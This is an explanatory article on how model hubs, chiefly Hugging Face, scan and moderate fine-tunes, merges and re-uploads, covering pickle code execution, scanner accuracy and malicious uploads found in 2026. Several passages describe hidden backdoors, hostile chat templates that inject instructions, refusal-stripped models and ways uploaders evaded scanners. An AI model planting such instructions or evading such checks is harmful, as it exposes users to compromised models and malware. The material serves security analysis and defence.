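# How model hubs moderate and scan fine-tunes, merges and re-uploads

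## What is a model hub, and what counts as a derivative model?

A model hub is a website where users upload AI models for other people to download or run. The best known is Hugging Face, which began in New York in 2016 as a start-up working on language software. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, wrote that researchers and companies used it more widely than any other machine learning platform, and that its position made it a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. Other hubs include Civitai, which concentrates on models that generate images; ModelScope, Alibaba's hub in China; and the model library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. GitHub, built for source code, hosts many of the tools that people use to alter models.

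Many of the models on these sites are altered copies of other models. The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can change them and publish the result, which is called a derivative model. The model it came from is its parent.

### What a repository contains

Every model on Hugging Face has its own repository, which contains its files, its documentation and a record of changes. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) describes these as Git repositories (Git is the system programmers use to track versions of code). The owner can therefore replace a file at any time, so a repository may later hold a different model under the same name and address.

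Suppose a laboratory publishes Heron-8B, an invented chat model with eight billion weights. The weight files take up nearly all the space in its repository, about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. They store the weights as tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. A short configuration file describes the architecture (the number, width and type of layers), and the loading software uses it to build an empty network before filling in the weights. The tokenizer files contain the table used to split text into the numbered pieces the model works with and to turn its output back into text.

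A repository can also include a chat template, a small program in a templating language called Jinja. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the software running the model passes the conversation through this program before every reply, to build the exact text that the model reads. The template usually does little more than mark where the user stops and the model starts. But it can also insert sentences that never appear in the chat window, so two repositories with identical weights can behave differently.

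Some repositories also include Python code for architectures that the standard loading library does not support. This code runs on the user's own computer once the user turns on a setting named `trust_remote_code`. The model card is a README.md file that describes the model and includes metadata for its licence, languages, task and parent model. The uploader or their training software fills in the metadata, and either can leave out the parent.

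Developers save weights in several serialization formats. Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, can call arbitrary functions during loading, so opening a pickle file can run hidden code. Hugging Face developed Safetensors in 2022 as an alternative. A Safetensors file stores only tensors and a short description of them, with no executable instructions, and the loader rejects the file unless the declared tensors fill it exactly. GGUF is a single-file format for running models locally. It contains a header, a metadata table, a table of tensors and the weights, in that order. The metadata usually include the chat template and, according to Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, can also include system instructions, which are standing orders to the model. Safetensors is designed only to make loading safe, and no format restricts how a model behaves once its weights are in memory.

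### Kinds of derivative

A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further. For example, someone trains Heron-8B on new examples and publishes a full new set of weights, any of which may differ from the original.

An adapter does a similar job with far fewer numbers. Its maker leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. In the most common method, LoRA, the user's software replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072, less than one per cent as many. An adapter repository may contain only these corrections, which are useless without the parent.

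A merge combines the weights of two or more models that share an architecture, so the merged model has more than one parent. The simplest method is a weighted average, *αW₁* + (1 − *α*)*W₂*, applied matrix by matrix, which needs no training data.

A quantized conversion stores the same model at lower precision so it fits on smaller machines. Rounding each 16-bit number to about four bits shrinks Heron-8B from 16 gigabytes to four or five. Whoever converts the model wants its behaviour to stay nearly the same, though almost every stored value changes slightly.

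A weight edit alters a particular behaviour or belief by applying a computed change directly to some of a model's weights, without an ordinary training run. The familiar example is the abliterated model, which has been edited to suppress its refusals of harmful requests. A plain re-upload leaves the weights unchanged. Its files can be byte-for-byte identical to the original's, while the account, name and model card are new.

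A model can go through several of these operations in turn. Suppose a medical software firm fine-tunes Heron-8B on clinical notes and publishes the result as Heron-Clinic. A hobbyist who finds it too cautious edits the weights to stop it refusing, and uploads Heron-Clinic-Free. A third person converts that model to a four-bit GGUF file and gives it a three-line model card. A fourth account then re-uploads the file, now three modifications removed from Heron-8B, as "Heron-8B-Medical-GGUF". Someone who downloads it from that account sees the laboratory's model name in the title and may find no mention of the hobbyist's edit, even if nobody meant to hide it.

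Hugging Face's metadata has four categories for a model's relation to its parent: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantization. There is no category for weight edits or re-uploads, so an uploader who declares the relation has to choose one of these four.

### The shape of model families

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gives the most detailed map of these relations. It collected metadata for all 1.86 million models then indexed on Hugging Face, along with the available model cards, and used the recorded parent models to draw family trees. One example is the tree of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which held 147 models over five generations. Granite had eighteen direct children, of which thirteen were quantizations and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own. The tree is fairly typical in that fine-tunes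 have descendants much more often than adapters or quantizations do. Many families have one well-known parent with many direct children and few later generations, but some lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

Derivatives tend to have shorter model cards than their parents. A parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". About 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs had different licences, and the changes were mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it restricts sexually explicit uses. When a child of a Gemma model carried a different licence, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, which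 contain no such conditions. A user who reads only the child's page may then not learn what the parent's developer forbade. Laufer and colleagues interpret the shift towards permissive licences as a sign that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of enforcement.

The study compared models by their metadata and cards without examining their weights, so the "family resemblance" it reports is a similarity in how models are described. It also relied on logged links, and found 191,072 from a parent to a fine-tune, about one for every ten models in the dataset. These limits matter for moderation because an undeclared derivative appears in such data as an unrelated model or as the founder of a new family. The family trees are therefore better read as a minimum count of derivatives.

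### How large the hubs are

Gorwa and Veale put the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at over 300,000 in August 2023. By 18 March 2024 there were 555,755, according to *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024). AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) estimated that Hugging Face took more than 1,000 days from the start of tracking in March 2022 to reach its first million models, and 335 days to add the second million.

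Growth has slowed a little since then. The number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. That is about 2,500 a day, compared with nearly 3,000 a day for the second million. Düzgün counted 3,273,389 repositories on 26 November 2026. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, with a total of 2.56 petabytes of weights according to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, or about 11 gigabytes per repository.

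Few of these models are downloaded often. In the summer report, 85.6 per cent of repositories had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent, about 44,000, accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. The number of original models is smaller still. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) treats about 1,500 mainline open language models as the foundation for the rest of that ecosystem.

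The most popular models have many derivatives. The summer report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The original developers made very few of these derivatives. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen's own team had published 54. People who want a Qwen model in that format are mostly choosing among third-party conversions.

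In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and said that Nvidia's engineers could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things. In October, Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. As of 4 December 2026, the companies still needed regulators' clearance and were still aiming to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*.

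### Three different problems

People use "malicious model" to mean at least three things, and a check that works for one may be useless for the others.

Sometimes loading the file can harm the user's computer. A pickle file might install a password stealer as it loads, before the user has typed a question, even if the weights inside are ordinary. Because the harmful code is in the file, a file scanner, which inspects uploads for dangerous code without running the model, may be able to detect it.

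A model openly made for a harmful use can have clean files and an honest model card, so somebody has to decide whether the hub should host it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", all terms for models without their safeguards. The tag alone doesn't settle whether to host a model, because people remove refusals for fiction and research as well as for crime. For the same reason, the 6,500 figure shouldn't be read as a count of models built to do harm.

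The hardest case is a model that secretly behaves differently from its description. A copy of Heron-Clinic might give the wrong dose for one drug and the right dose for every other. Or it might contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Such a model can come as a valid Safetensors file with a plausible card, and a user who tries a few dozen questions will probably notice nothing. Finding the change requires comparing the weights with the parent's, if anyone knows the parent, or running the model on a large number of inputs and judging the answers.

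Chat templates blur these lines somewhat. A template is a program inside the upload, which seems to make it a matter for file scanners, but it can also change a model's answers without directly touching the user's computer. A hostile template can add a hidden instruction to the conversation, causing an otherwise reliable model to give misleading answers even though its weights are unchanged.

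## How do the hub's file scanners work, and how accurate are they?

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with a mixture of free tools and services from security companies, and it shows the results beside each file. The scanners look for dangerous code and for passwords that uploaders left in their files by mistake. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared five widely used hubs and found documented scanning only at Hugging Face. The other four, Kaggle, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub, relied on restricted file formats, isolated computing environments or the user's caution.

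### From upload to scan result

Suppose someone fine-tunes Heron-8B and uploads the result as a pickle file called `pytorch_model.bin`. The upload is a commit (a recorded change to the repository), and each commit triggers a new round of scans.

One of the tools is ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, it runs on every file in a repository and takes up to a few minutes. For years it was of little use against harmful model files. In mid-2025, Cisco announced an update that lets ClamAV detect code-execution risks in common model files such as `.pt` and `.pkl`, and agreed to provide scanning for every public file uploaded to the hub. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, an older page, still has an outdated warning that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits.

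PickleScan reads only pickle files. It extracts the names of the functions and classes that a file would import when loaded, without loading the file. Hugging Face displays these names next to the file and highlights any import that looks suspicious.

Another tool protects uploaders, who sometimes leave passwords or access keys in their code, more than downloaders. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, a program called TruffleHog searches each upload for these keys and tries them against the services they belong to. Hugging Face emails the owner about any that work, unless the owner has turned the emails off. The company that makes TruffleHog later searched every public dataset on the hub, and Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, reported 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them. The figure covers datasets, so it isn't direct evidence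 about model repositories. It also doesn't distinguish keys that the hub's scan missed from keys whose owners ignored the email.

Two commercial scanners cover more formats. Protect AI's Guardian, which Hugging Face added in October 2024, checks files in public repositories for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to the Protect AI page in Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation. (Keras is a neural-network library with its own file format.) Guardian also unpacks compressed archives inside a model file. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, it treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code seems to be for.

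JFrog's scanner, which joined the hub in March 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. According to the JFrog page in Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation, it is designed to reduce false positives by parsing any code it finds in a model file and checking for malicious use. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists PyTorch, NumPy, TensorFlow and GGUF among the formats the scanner reads, but not Safetensors. The scans run every few hours, so a new file can be public for a while before JFrog examines it.

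Since October 2025, file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal, a large malware database. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) explains that the hub computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's bytes, and checks whether VirusTotal has already analysed a file with the same hash. The file itself stays on Hugging Face. Hugging Face said that VirusTotal would "continuously" scan more than 2.2 million public repositories, but the procedure only looks up existing results. This works for known malware that someone uploads again. A newly trained Heron-8B fine-tune has a new hash, so the lookup returns nothing about it. VirusTotal (2025) said it was also adding support for PickleScan and similar tools to its own analysis.

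### How a pickle file runs code

Python's pickle format is designed to save almost any object, including objects that need some code to rebuild them, so a pickle file is a sequence of instructions with data mixed in. The loader runs the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values where instructions add to or take from the top. Most instructions only put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or gather several values into a list.

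Hugging Face singles out three instructions as dangerous. `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` import a function or class by name, and `REDUCE` calls a function. A very small pickle file could use two of them to print the word "hello" while it loads:

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` (`builtins`, `print`) | Imports Python's `print` function and places it on the stack | `print` |
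| `UNICODE` (`hello`) | Adds a piece of text | `print`, `'hello'` |
| `TUPLE1` | Packs the text into a set of arguments | `print`, `('hello',)` |
| `REDUCE` | Removes both items, calls `print('hello')` and adds the result | `None` |
| `STOP` | Ends the process and returns the top item | empty |

The word appears on the screen at the fourth step, before the user has done anything with the model. The file contains the name `print` but not the function's code, so the loader finds the matching function in the user's Python installation. This only weakly limits an attacker to functions the user already has, because Python includes functions such as `exec`, which runs any text as a program.

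Ordinary models depend on the same instructions. PyTorch, the most common library for training neural networks, saves each tensor as a call to a function that rebuilds it from stored bytes. A pickle copy of Heron-8B would contain hundreds of these calls, and a scanner that rejected every file with a `REDUCE` instruction would reject almost every PyTorch model. PickleScan therefore has to determine which imports are acceptable. It can do this safely because a standard Python module lists a pickle file's instructions without running them.

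Safetensors files avoid the problem because they contain no executable instructions. The loader reads each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, then copies the bytes into memory. A scanner that searches for imports will therefore find none, even if someone has edited the weights.

A model file can still be dangerous even if it contains no instructions. Keras and Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for models built with the scikit-learn library, both describe a model in JSON, a text format. Both were meant to be safer than pickle, but Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in the two libraries, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code. The libraries' developers have since fixed them. Two of the flaws came from older, pickle-based loading methods that the libraries still supported. The other four were in the software that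 turned the JSON description back into Python objects, because a description that can specify any object can also specify a dangerous one. A Safetensors header, by contrast, can describe only arrays of numbers.

Pickle is still common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of the repositories, or 9.3 per cent. The most popular of these files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month, and Nvidia and IBM had published others. The 929 include any repositories that also offer a Safetensors copy.

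### Judging imports by name

The simplest way to judge a pickle file is to compare its imports with a list. The scanner can use a denylist of functions known to be dangerous and flag any file that imports one of them, or use an allowlist of functions known to be harmless and flag any file that imports something not on it.

*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, argues against denylists because nobody can compile a complete one, which would have to cover every dangerous function in virtually every Python library. An allowlist can be short, because most models import the same few functions. The firm built one from 3,000 pickle files in Hugging Face's most downloaded repositories and added it to its scanner, Fickling. The list includes only functions that cannot run code, change an object's attributes, import other objects or start a second round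 of unpickling. In the firm's own test, the updated scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99 per cent of the clean ones. The firm had made the malicious files by inserting harmful instructions into clean ones, so the test didn't measure performance on files made by real attackers.

By contrast, Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5 per cent of the harmless files in their benchmark. They attribute the false alarms to Fickling's default allowlist, which permits only a few basic Python functions such as `set` and `bool`, so almost any real model fails. Trail of Bits tested the longer list, which users have to switch on. The difference suggests how much an allowlist's accuracy depends on the work of maintaining it.

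A strict allowlist can also stop people from using legitimate models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a research tool that blocks any import outside its list, failed on 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' evaluation. Thirty-six of the failures were YOLO models, a popular family for detecting objects in images.

YOLO models are hard for scanners to classify because they import `getattr`, a function that fetches a named part of an object. In JFrog's (2025) examples, a harmless YOLO file may contain `getattr(Detect, 'forward')`, which fetches the function that runs the model's detection step. A malicious file could contain `getattr(os, 'system')`, which fetches the function that sends commands to the operating system. Both files import `getattr`, and only the arguments differ. A scanner with `getattr` on its denylist therefore flags many harmless YOLO models, while one without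 it may pass the malicious file.

### What the labels mean and what follows from them

PickleScan checks a file's imports against a list of harmless functions and a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face appears to base its pickle labels on these lists. A file is "safe" if all its imports are on the harmless list and "unsafe" if any are on the dangerous list, while "caution" covers imports on neither. Hugging Face says that it maintains its lists on a "best-effort" basis and doesn't audit Python packages for safety, and that the scan is "not 100% foolproof".

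The other scanners report in their own terms, such as "No issue" or "Suspicious". Hugging Face then gives the file an overall label, which Digregorio and colleagues found to be the most severe result from any scanner. A single detection, even a false alarm, is therefore enough to mark a file unsafe. An overall "Safe" means only that no scanner reported a problem, which doesn't guarantee that any of them could read the file's format.

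Hugging Face leaves a flagged file available but warns visitors to the repository and advises the owner to remove the file. Once the owner does, the repository returns to "safe". In an older forum thread, *About unsafe file on hugging face*, Harsh12 asked whether a flagged 485-megabyte pickle file could get the account closed. The reply was that the flag was just a warning to users and the owner. Harsh12 then pointed out that the advice was hard to follow because the app would stop working without the file.

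Automatic blocking is available as a product for organisations. Protect AI offers it to Guardian customers, and JFrog sells a service that stops a company's staff from downloading models it considers high-risk. Individuals who download from the site see the label and must decide for themselves what to do.

Owners have little recourse when a scanner wrongly flags their files. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, someone whose organisation had several flagged repositories asked how to report the mistake. The person who answered knew of no definite procedure and pointed to the line in Hugging Face's documentation that invites users to send an email.

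A file can also have no scan result. Hugging Face says that a missing badge may mean the scan is still running, the file is queued or an error occurred, but visitors can't tell which. PickleScan, however, returns separate codes for a clean file, a dangerous file and a failed scan, according to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*.

### How many warnings are false alarms?

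By its own count, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. That is nearly seven issues per affected model and, if each model had its own repository, about one affected repository in 27. Guardian reports any feature that could run code, including features that developers use for ordinary reasons, so these figures are not a count of malware.

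JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, published a much less favourable assessment of the hub's warnings in March 2025. It reported that more than 28,000 models were marked "suspicious", including a legitimate model with three million downloads a month, and argued that users were learning to ignore the mark. JFrog uses its best-known figure, 96 per cent, in two different claims. It says that its scanner eliminates 96 per cent of the false positives from other scanners on the hub, and also that more than 96 per cent of the models that pickle scanning flagged as unsafe were harmless.

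Even if 96% of the models flagged by the hub's pickle scan are harmless, JFrog's scanner may not clear 96% of those harmless models. If the hub flags 1,000 models and 960 are harmless, JFrog's scanner would have to clear about 922 of the 960. The claim that 96% of flagged models are harmless is the better supported of the two, because Qin and colleagues later found much the same thing independently.

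The researchers looked up Hugging Face's labels for the pickle files in their survey. Of 8,859 files with a valid result, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 were "caution" and 21 were "unsafe". They read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used `getattr` in the ordinary way. The survey covered popular repositories, which probably contain less malware than the rest of the hub, so the "unsafe" label may be more accurate on obscure uploads.

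About a third of the labelled files had a "caution" label, including one from Nvidia with 1.5 million downloads a month. A warning this common among popular pickle files gives users little reason to avoid any particular one.

Qin and colleagues also ran PickleScan themselves on 706 harmless files, and it wrongly flagged 177 of them, or 25.1 per cent. This rate is not an estimate for the whole hub, because the sample combined the 21 "unsafe" files, which PickleScan was bound to flag, with 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no valid result. Without the 21, PickleScan flagged 156 of 685, or about 23 per cent, but those files may have been unusual in whatever way left them without a result.

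Some accurate warnings also matter less than they seem to. In *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*, the security company Mend.io sets aside warnings about `training_args.bin` when deciding which flagged models to investigate. This file records fine-tuning settings and plays no part in normal loading, so someone who only wants to run the model may never open it.

### What do the scanners miss?

Researchers have repeatedly found malicious files that Hugging Face's scanners had passed, including the two models described in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. These discoveries don't show how often the scanners miss malicious files, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

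With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues ran a small controlled test in which they uploaded demonstration exploits for the six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. Each exploit would open a command line on the computer of anyone who loaded it. They didn't disguise the files, and they uploaded them several weeks after the flaws became public, so the scanner companies had some time to prepare. For comparison, they also uploaded five Keras files, one malicious and four harmless.

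Hugging Face labelled three of the six exploits "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth never received a label because JFrog's scan stayed in the queue, even after the researchers uploaded the file again. Both exploits labelled "Safe" were Skops files, a format none of the scanners supported. JFrog returned "not a model" for them, and Protect AI returned "No issue", which it also uses for files it has examined and found clean. Hugging Face's system combined these results into the "Safe" label. The scanners' detection rules mattered less here than the decision to treat unread files as safe, which a hub could correct by showing "not scanned".

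Using several scanners helped with one of the Keras exploits, which only Protect AI detected. Its warning was enough to make the overall label "Unsafe". When Hugging Face earlier announced new detection rules from Protect AI, it cited this flaw as an example of what they would catch. PickleScan and ClamAV flagged none of the eleven files.

The comparison files also revealed false positives. Two of the harmless files contained a Lambda layer, a part of a Keras model that can hold the author's own Python code. The layer did nothing, but Protect AI marked both files "Suspicious" and JFrog marked both "Unsafe", with an explanation that referred to malicious code. Earlier that year, JFrog had criticised other scanners for flagging Lambda layers without examining the code inside them. JFrog did detect a `.keras` file whose Lambda layer opened a command line, while Protect AI found no issue in it.

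Eleven files tested once are too few to calculate an error rate, and the companies may have improved their scanners since then. But the misleading "Safe" labels matter because people rely on them. The same team surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners. The researchers recruited respondents through their contacts and social media, so the sample may not be typical.

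In Qin and colleagues' survey, 685 pickle files, about 7 per cent of those found, lacked a valid scan label. One, from IBM's Granite family, had 2.6 million downloads a month. The researchers inspected all 685 and found no malicious instructions. They did not inspect the 5,840 files labelled "safe", so the survey doesn't measure how many harmful files received that label.

### Judging an import by its use

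Qin and colleagues built the DITTO scanner to try to solve the `getattr` problem by examining what a file does with each import. It works in three stages.

DITTO first lets the normal loading software, such as PyTorch, open the model file and locate the pickle instructions. It then imitates the stack machine that would run them. It carries out the routine instructions, but for a potentially dangerous import or call it puts a placeholder on the stack and records what the file would have done. It also records any later instruction that uses the placeholder. This produces a history of every sensitive import, its arguments and its later uses, without running any of the dangerous code.

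The full history averages 2,995 entries per file. In the second stage, DITTO discards entries that involve only functions on PyTorch's allowlist, which leaves an average of 404. For one malicious file, this reduced 258 entries to two: the import of `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and the call that passed it the attacker's text.

The researchers gave what remained to a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and asked it whether the recorded steps served only to rebuild a model or did something else. It also had to explain its answer so that a person could check the verdict against the record.

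The team tested DITTO and three existing scanners, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelScan, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist. Labelling the files can itself be difficult. An earlier collection listed one file as malicious, but the team inspected it, ran it in isolation and found it harmless.

| Scanner | Files it could scan (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
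|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling (default list) | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The percentages cover only the files that each tool managed to scan, which makes the older tools look better. All three older tools failed to scan seven of the malicious files, and those seven don't count as misses. If a hub treated unscannable files as safe, PickleScan's miss rate would be at least 7 in 92, or nearly 8 per cent. Treating them as dangerous could keep the rate at zero but would cause some extra false alarms.

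DITTO missed none of the 92 malicious pickle files, but even if they were a random sample of all such files, its true miss rate could still be about 3 per cent. The sample wasn't random. It represented kinds of attack that the researchers already knew about, and included two files that the team had built itself. An attacker who has studied DITTO may be better at evading it.

The language model is the least predictable part. DITTO raised 20 false alarms across three runs, about seven per run. In seven of the 20 cases, the model described the file as harmless in its explanation but then gave the opposite verdict. In the other 13, the record had too little information to rule out an attack, and the model flagged the file as a precaution. When the team gave the model the full history instead of the shortened one, the false alarms in a run rose from seven to 50.

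The results also changed with the language model. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite made no mistakes, while GPT-4.1-nano raised only three false alarms but missed 24 malicious files. Those 24 were demonstrations that did no damage, for example by running a command to print a message. Qin and colleagues count such files as attacks, and JFrog does the same for a model that merely opens the Windows calculator, because a file that can run one command can run another. GPT-4.1-nano in effect classified files by the harm their particular command did. A hub that used a language model this way would need to specify in its instructions whether harmless demonstrations count as malicious. It would also have to consider whether an uploader could influence the verdict. The researchers' one preliminary attempt to mislead DITTO failed, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

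On a real hub, most of DITTO's warnings could be false alarms, despite its low false-alarm rate. Almost 9 per cent of the benchmark files were malicious, but the share among popular uploads is probably far lower. A false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent would produce about 67 false alarms among the 9,544 pickle files in the survey. If ten of those files were malicious and DITTO caught them all, 67 of its 77 warnings would be wrong. A small team could still read 77 short reports, but could hardly review the 2,998 files that Hugging Face's present system labelled "caution" in the same survey. At 4.2 seconds per file, scanning all 9,544 would take about eleven hours on the researchers' laptop, with the language model running on an outside service.

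## Which malicious uploads have been found, and who found them?

In the main cases of 2026, outside researchers reported 58 malicious or related repositories on Hugging Face. Most of these researchers work for security companies, some of which sell scanners. Hugging Face usually removed or disabled the repositories soon after a report. The reports give download counts, but these don't measure how many people downloaded the repositories, and uploaders can inflate them.

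One of the smaller finds was a pickle file. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository whose configuration file declared a 24-layer Qwen2 model. Such a model needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weight file was only 10.2 kilobytes, so comparing its size with the declared architecture would have exposed it. The file held instructions that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The attacker had packed it in an old PyTorch archive format that the scanners couldn't read, and every scan was either marked "No issue" or still queued. The file had 108 downloads in three days, and Hugging Face removed it after the report.

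In the other case, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) examined a repository that Hugging Face's scanners had already flagged as unsafe. Anyone could still download it when Ali reported it on 5 May. The repository was supposedly a test of LoRA weights, but loading its two pickle files collected information about the computer, including settings that often contain passwords, and opened connections to outside servers.

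### The fake OpenAI privacy filter

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in an imitation, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, which had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

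The script began with fake training output, so it looked like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message. Because the attacker kept the command on another site, they could change it without making a new commit, which would have triggered the hub's scans.

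The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, so the number of real ones is unknown. The inflated numbers could still have helped the repository reach the trending list, where ordinary users would find it.

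Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six more repositories with nearly the same script. Several were named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. All six dated from 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer identified the fake privacy filter.

Hugging Face confirmed that the fake privacy filter broke its terms, and removed it. The Hacker News (2026) connected the attack to malware used by Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group, because one of the attacker's web addresses had also distributed a program that contacted a server from an earlier campaign. HiddenLayer says only that the two campaigns are "possibly linked".

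### Python code that runs during loading

Victims of the fake privacy filter had to start the script themselves, but a repository's code can run automatically when `trust_remote_code` is turned on. Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual software for loading these models, first reads the configuration file. If an entry in that file points to Python files in the repository, the library downloads and runs them to build the network before it reads any weights. The code has the same access to the computer as the user's other programs.

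In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted repositories with custom code, which they identified by the hub's custom-code tag or by Python files with the names that loading software expects. These made up 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74 per cent) and 4.65 per cent of those on ModelScope. New repositories with custom code peaked on Hugging Face in April 2025 at 4,898, or about 160 a day, so a hub that wanted to examine custom code would need to check only a small part of its uploads.

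Existing file scanners do little to find malicious uploads. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar tools on the repositories, and none reported anything in the code that could run during loading. The tools mainly examine saved model files, not ordinary Python.

General-purpose code checkers can flag careless code as well as malicious code, so the share of repositories they flag isn't an estimate of how much malware there is. One checker, Bandit, found at least one weakness in 7.7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78 per cent of its findings were `assert` statements, which programmers routinely use to check their assumptions. Another, Semgrep, flagged 4.6 per cent of the repositories, mostly for unsafe ways of loading data.

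An attacker began using custom code in September 2026 to take over servers with graphics processors. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, apparently to attract people who use Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers. The most popular, `qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it if it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

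Pluto found the first wave through backup files the attacker accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. The attacker then published a version that could break out of a container, an isolated environment that many companies use to limit what a program can access.

The fake `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Hugging Face's scanners from Protect AI and JFrog had not detected the malicious code. By 31 October, the company had blocked the repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

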